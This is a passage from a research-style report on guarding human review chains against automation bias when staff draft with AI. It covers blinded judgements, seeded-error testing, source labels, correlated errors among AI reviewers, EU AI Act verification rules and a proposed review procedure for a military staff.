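The main objection to answering first is that it can waste good advice. Doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, and the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group. Trials of this kind also reveal little about rare errors. *Thinking Twice* (2026) found that people did better on brain-teasers when they first tried them without help, but the AI in that study gave only helpful answers.

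Busy staff might also type in a token answer or skip the step. The AI company TinyFish reports that the makers of the cancer-detection tool Paige Prostate dealt with this in the study behind the tool's US authorisation. They required pathologists to enter their own classification in an electronic form before the assisted reading. A staff system could similarly keep the AI tool locked until the officer has saved an answer.

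### Separate judgements and blinded review

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a stricter arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

A simulation of this arrangement recombined more than 41,000 past decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. The arrangement was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice directly. It required the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

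When the AI was wrong, however, this arrangement did about 12 points worse than direct advice. Suppose there are two possible answers and each person is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both people have to be right to overrule a wrong answer from the AI, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong, so it is right 91 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the arrangement is right about 83 per cent of the time, but it lets through more than half of the AI's errors.

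An organisation that mainly wants to avoid those errors should examine the evidence when there is a disagreement, rather than settle it by majority vote. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest that an outside auditor or a committee should examine disagreements between a person and an AI.

Blinded second review protects the next step in the chain, where a supervisor reviews the work of the person who used the AI. In the experiments on pairs, hiding the first checker's results preserved the second checker's effort in a demanding task but made little difference in a simpler one. A supervisor cannot edit a draft without reading it, so a practical version would hide the draft only until the supervisor has read the question and the main sources and written a one-line answer.

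This costs the supervisor reading time on every paper. It also does nothing about shared errors.

### Accountability for accuracy

A reviewer who expects to answer for mistakes has a reason to look for them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. This is consistent with the later finding that people who share a monitoring job keep up their effort if they expect individual feedback.

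The design could protect any layer, but its effect depends on what reviewers are accountable for. Managers in the Frankfurt and Berlin experiment, for example, taught people to follow the AI by penalising them for rejecting its advice. An organisation can reward accuracy only after it finds out who was right, which can take years in intelligence work. Until then, it can assess whether reviewers opened the evidence and gave sound reasons.

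Encouraging people to overrule the AI freely can also backfire. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment with 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company whose AI set the amount of stock for each machine. Workers who could override it freely reduced stock by 1.95 per cent but also cut sales by 1.19 per cent. Workers who could lower the AI's figure for only two products per machine reduced stock by 1.28 per cent without hurting sales, because they chose their overrides better.

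A similar limit on objections would be dangerous in an intelligence agency, where there might be more errors in a single day than the limit allows reviewers to raise. But asking reviewers to rank their objections by importance might encourage the same selectivity without preventing anyone from objecting.

### Seeded errors

Deliberately planted errors can show whether any of these measures works, and may also improve checking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Airport security software counters this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images. After the screener responds, the software reveals the fake and records whether the screener caught it.

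A staff could test its reviewers by planting errors in documents. A tester might change "is trying to acquire" to "has acquired" in a copy of a sound draft and send it to a supervisor in the normal way. If the supervisor catches 22 of 40 such errors over a year, the estimated detection rate is 55 per cent. With so few tests, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 40 to 70 per cent.

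A test with 40 seeded errors is enough to show that a check is nearly worthless, but not to track small changes. If a supervisor caught 22 of 40 one year and 14 of 40 the next, the fall from 55 to 35 per cent could be chance. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 380 seeded errors, which is realistic for a whole agency but not for one person.

The result can also be used to estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose the supervisor caught 11 real errors in the same year. If real errors are as hard to spot as seeded ones, there were about 20 in all (11 ÷ 0.55), and 9 of them went up the chain. Given the confidence interval, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 17.

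TinyFish recommends making seeded items indistinguishable from real work, tracking each reviewer separately and testing continuously, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Testers should also include unaltered drafts and count false alarms, or a supervisor could score 100 per cent by rejecting everything.

Writing believable errors takes skill and time. Testers also tend to plant mistakes they can think of, such as a wrong date, while the dangerous error may be an assumption everyone shares. The most serious objection is that a seeded error could escape the test, as the simulated missile attack did in 1979. A tester therefore has to withhold each altered draft from the next layer once the supervisor signs it, so this method measures only one layer at a time.

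### Source labels and links to evidence

A general AI label seems to do little for later readers, since it did not help managers catch more errors. A more useful label might mark individual statements and link each one to its source passage. A reader who saw "has acquired" could then open the source and find "trying to acquire".

The order in which a reader sees an AI summary and the source material may matter. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people customer reviews of products and AI summaries of reviews, in varying order. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

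The opinions in this experiment were about dog leashes and cameras and had no right answer, so the experiment supports showing evidence first but does not establish that doing so catches errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives another reason to hold back the AI's conclusion. In that study, recommendations made participants more willing to say yes but no better at telling right from wrong.

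Labels take work to maintain, especially after three people have edited a paragraph. They can also create false confidence, as in the Lacey case, where each lawyer assumed that someone had checked the citations. A label should therefore distinguish "AI supplied this source" from "a named person opened this source". Too many labels, however, could teach people to ignore them. TinyFish cites a study of 112 primary-care clinicians in which each extra alert during a patient's visit cut the odds of acceptance by 30 per cent.

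The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with an AI, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Otherwise, agreeing takes no effort. The textbook does not report a trial of either measure.

### Checks that use a different source

A check against separate evidence can catch errors that everyone in the chain would otherwise share. Support for this comes mainly from individual cases, such as the missile warnings that officers identified as false using direct sensor data.

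The reviewer looks for evidence that did not contribute to the AI's answer and that would probably look different if the claim were false. For a claim about a ship's cargo, a port inspection record might qualify, but a second news report of the same leak would not.

A supervisor may lack the clearance, contacts or time to obtain a second source. Sources can also seem separate when they are not, as when foreign intelligence services exchanged reports on Iraq. Suppose a truly independent source would wrongly confirm a false claim 10 per cent of the time. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the second source merely copied the first, the risk of a false confirmation rises to 37 per cent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1). Reviewers should therefore trace where the second source got its information before they count it.

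### Assigned dissent and rotation

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured conclusion. This protects later reviewers, who find it awkward to object after others have approved. Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation.

Assigning a devil's advocate can also fail. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who played the role with people who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas from the rest of the group. Listeners can dismiss an assigned critic as someone doing a job, and a leader can point to the exercise later as proof that the group considered the alternatives.

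An organisation might do better to look for someone who already disagrees. The State and Energy Departments, for example, disagreed with parts of the Iraq estimate. If nobody disagrees, an assigned critic needs time and access to the original evidence, because a critic who has only the summary will produce mostly rhetoric. This work takes a capable analyst some hours for each assessment, so few assessments will justify it.

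Habituation may explain the rising approvals among software reviewers. Rotating reviewers might counter it, but that study did not test rotation. Rotation also means losing reviewers' knowledge of where a particular author or tool tends to go wrong. If every office uses the same AI, a supervisor who moves to another team keeps the same habits in using it. An organisation could rotate a few supervisors and compare how many deliberately planted errors they catch before and after the move.

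### Whether a second AI can supply independence

Reviewing with a second AI is cheaper than any of these measures and avoids the problem of reviewers getting bored. However, the second AI may make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the draft.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviewers' criticisms of papers submitted to *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. For 53 papers, the researchers compared panels of three reviewers, counting a criticism as distinct if no other panel member had made a similar one.

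| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Distinct criticisms | Distinct, correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Two humans, one AI | 21.4 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| One human, two AIs | 17.1 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The gap between 3.1 and 11.5 is partly artificial, because each AI could make at most five criticisms and the humans had no limit. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a GPT model's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. But the limit does not explain why the AIs repeated one another more. Only 24 per cent of the AI panel's criticisms were distinct, compared with 45 per cent of the human panel's, even though the humans wrote twice as many and so had more chances to repeat one another.

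The count also leaves out criticisms that more than one reviewer made. If two or three reviewers made each of these, the AI panel raised roughly six to eight different points in total and the human panel 16 to 19.

The overlap extends to errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A panel of n judges with average error correlation r is equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, or 3.5 here. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1 ÷ r, or about 4.8.

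Another panel, described in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), did worse. Its nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Choosing a better model or another supplier may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. More recently, Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among leading models, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between two different kinds of AI judge.

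These results are a good reason not to count a second AI's approval as a second opinion, although people's errors are correlated too. They are a weaker reason not to use a second AI at all. When an AI replaced one human in Kim and colleagues' panels, the number of useful distinct criticisms stayed at 3.9, and the total number that authors had to read fell by 17 per cent. The AIs also read computer code that human reviewers seldom opened. An AI check is therefore most useful as an addition, particularly if it has access to records that the drafting AI did not use.

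### What the rules require

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rule would not govern most of the chains in which a false match could lead to a military strike. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the rule's start to 2 December 2027.

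"Separately" is also weaker than "blindly", because two officers could both look at the machine's match, and the second could know that the first had approved it, as the verifier did in the Mayfield case. The Act's introductory text suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications.

US intelligence directives deal more with what a report contains than with how people review it. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. Directive 206 requires them to cite and describe their sources. Both would help a supervisor notice the difference between "trying to acquire" and "has acquired". Neither requires the supervisor to open a source or form a view before reading the draft's conclusion. A well-formatted AI draft could also appear to meet the standards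 even if nobody had done the thinking they call for.

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue that a reviewer's judgement in academic publishing should not influence a decision until someone else has independently checked its clarity, evidence and reasoning. They have not tested the idea, and it would add another review to a system already short of reviewers.

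### A procedure for a three-layer staff

No trial has combined these measures in a working chain of command. The best-supported ones are an early recorded judgement, individual accountability, and a check against separate evidence. Seeding errors into papers can then test whether the measures work. In a hypothetical staff, an action officer drafts papers with AI, a branch chief reviews them and a director approves them. One paper recommends intercepting a ship because a country "has acquired" a technology.

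1. Before opening the AI tool, the officer reads the main sources and saves a short answer, a level of confidence and the biggest doubt. This takes about five minutes beyond the reading.
2. The officer drafts with AI, marks the statements it supplied, and links the two or three claims that the recommendation depends on to the original passages.
3. The branch chief sees the question and those passages first and saves a one-line answer, then opens the draft. The chief checks each key claim against its source and signs a note of what he or she opened. This takes about 25 minutes.
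4. If the officer, the chief and the AI disagree, someone with access to other evidence examines the point. They do not vote on it.
5. The director receives the draft with both early answers, the remaining doubts and the chief's note. Before approving an action that is hard to reverse, the director asks for one source that did not feed the AI's draft.

In this example, the chief would probably find the error at the third step, by reading "trying to acquire" before the draft's firmer wording. If the chief missed it, the director would still see any doubt the officer recorded at the start.

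The extra half-hour per paper adds up to 100 hours a month for a staff that produces 200 papers a month. If only 20 of them could lead to something hard to reverse, such as a boarding or a strike, using the full procedure only for those would take 10 hours. The staff could audit a random sample of the rest.

A tester would also send each branch chief three or four seeded errors a month and give the chief the results in private. The staff could test the procedure by introducing it in half of its branches. If it raised the detection rate from 40 to 60 per cent, about 100 seeded errors in each half would give a good chance of seeing the difference.

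Urgent decisions need something shorter, and they may need it more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found signs that AI advice pulled people's estimates further towards it when they were under time pressure. With ten minutes to decide, the staff could keep three steps:

- The officer and the chief each state their own reading of the evidence before anyone reads out the AI's.
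- One person opens the original source for the claim that matters most, while another looks for a source that the AI did not use.
- The commander may order preparations that are easy to undo, such as sending aircraft up, but holds back the boarding or the strike until both have reported.

If no separate source is available in time, the chief tells the commander so plainly, and the commander decides whether waiting is more dangerous than acting on an unverified claim. The staff then completes the full procedure within a day, while people still remember what they knew and when.
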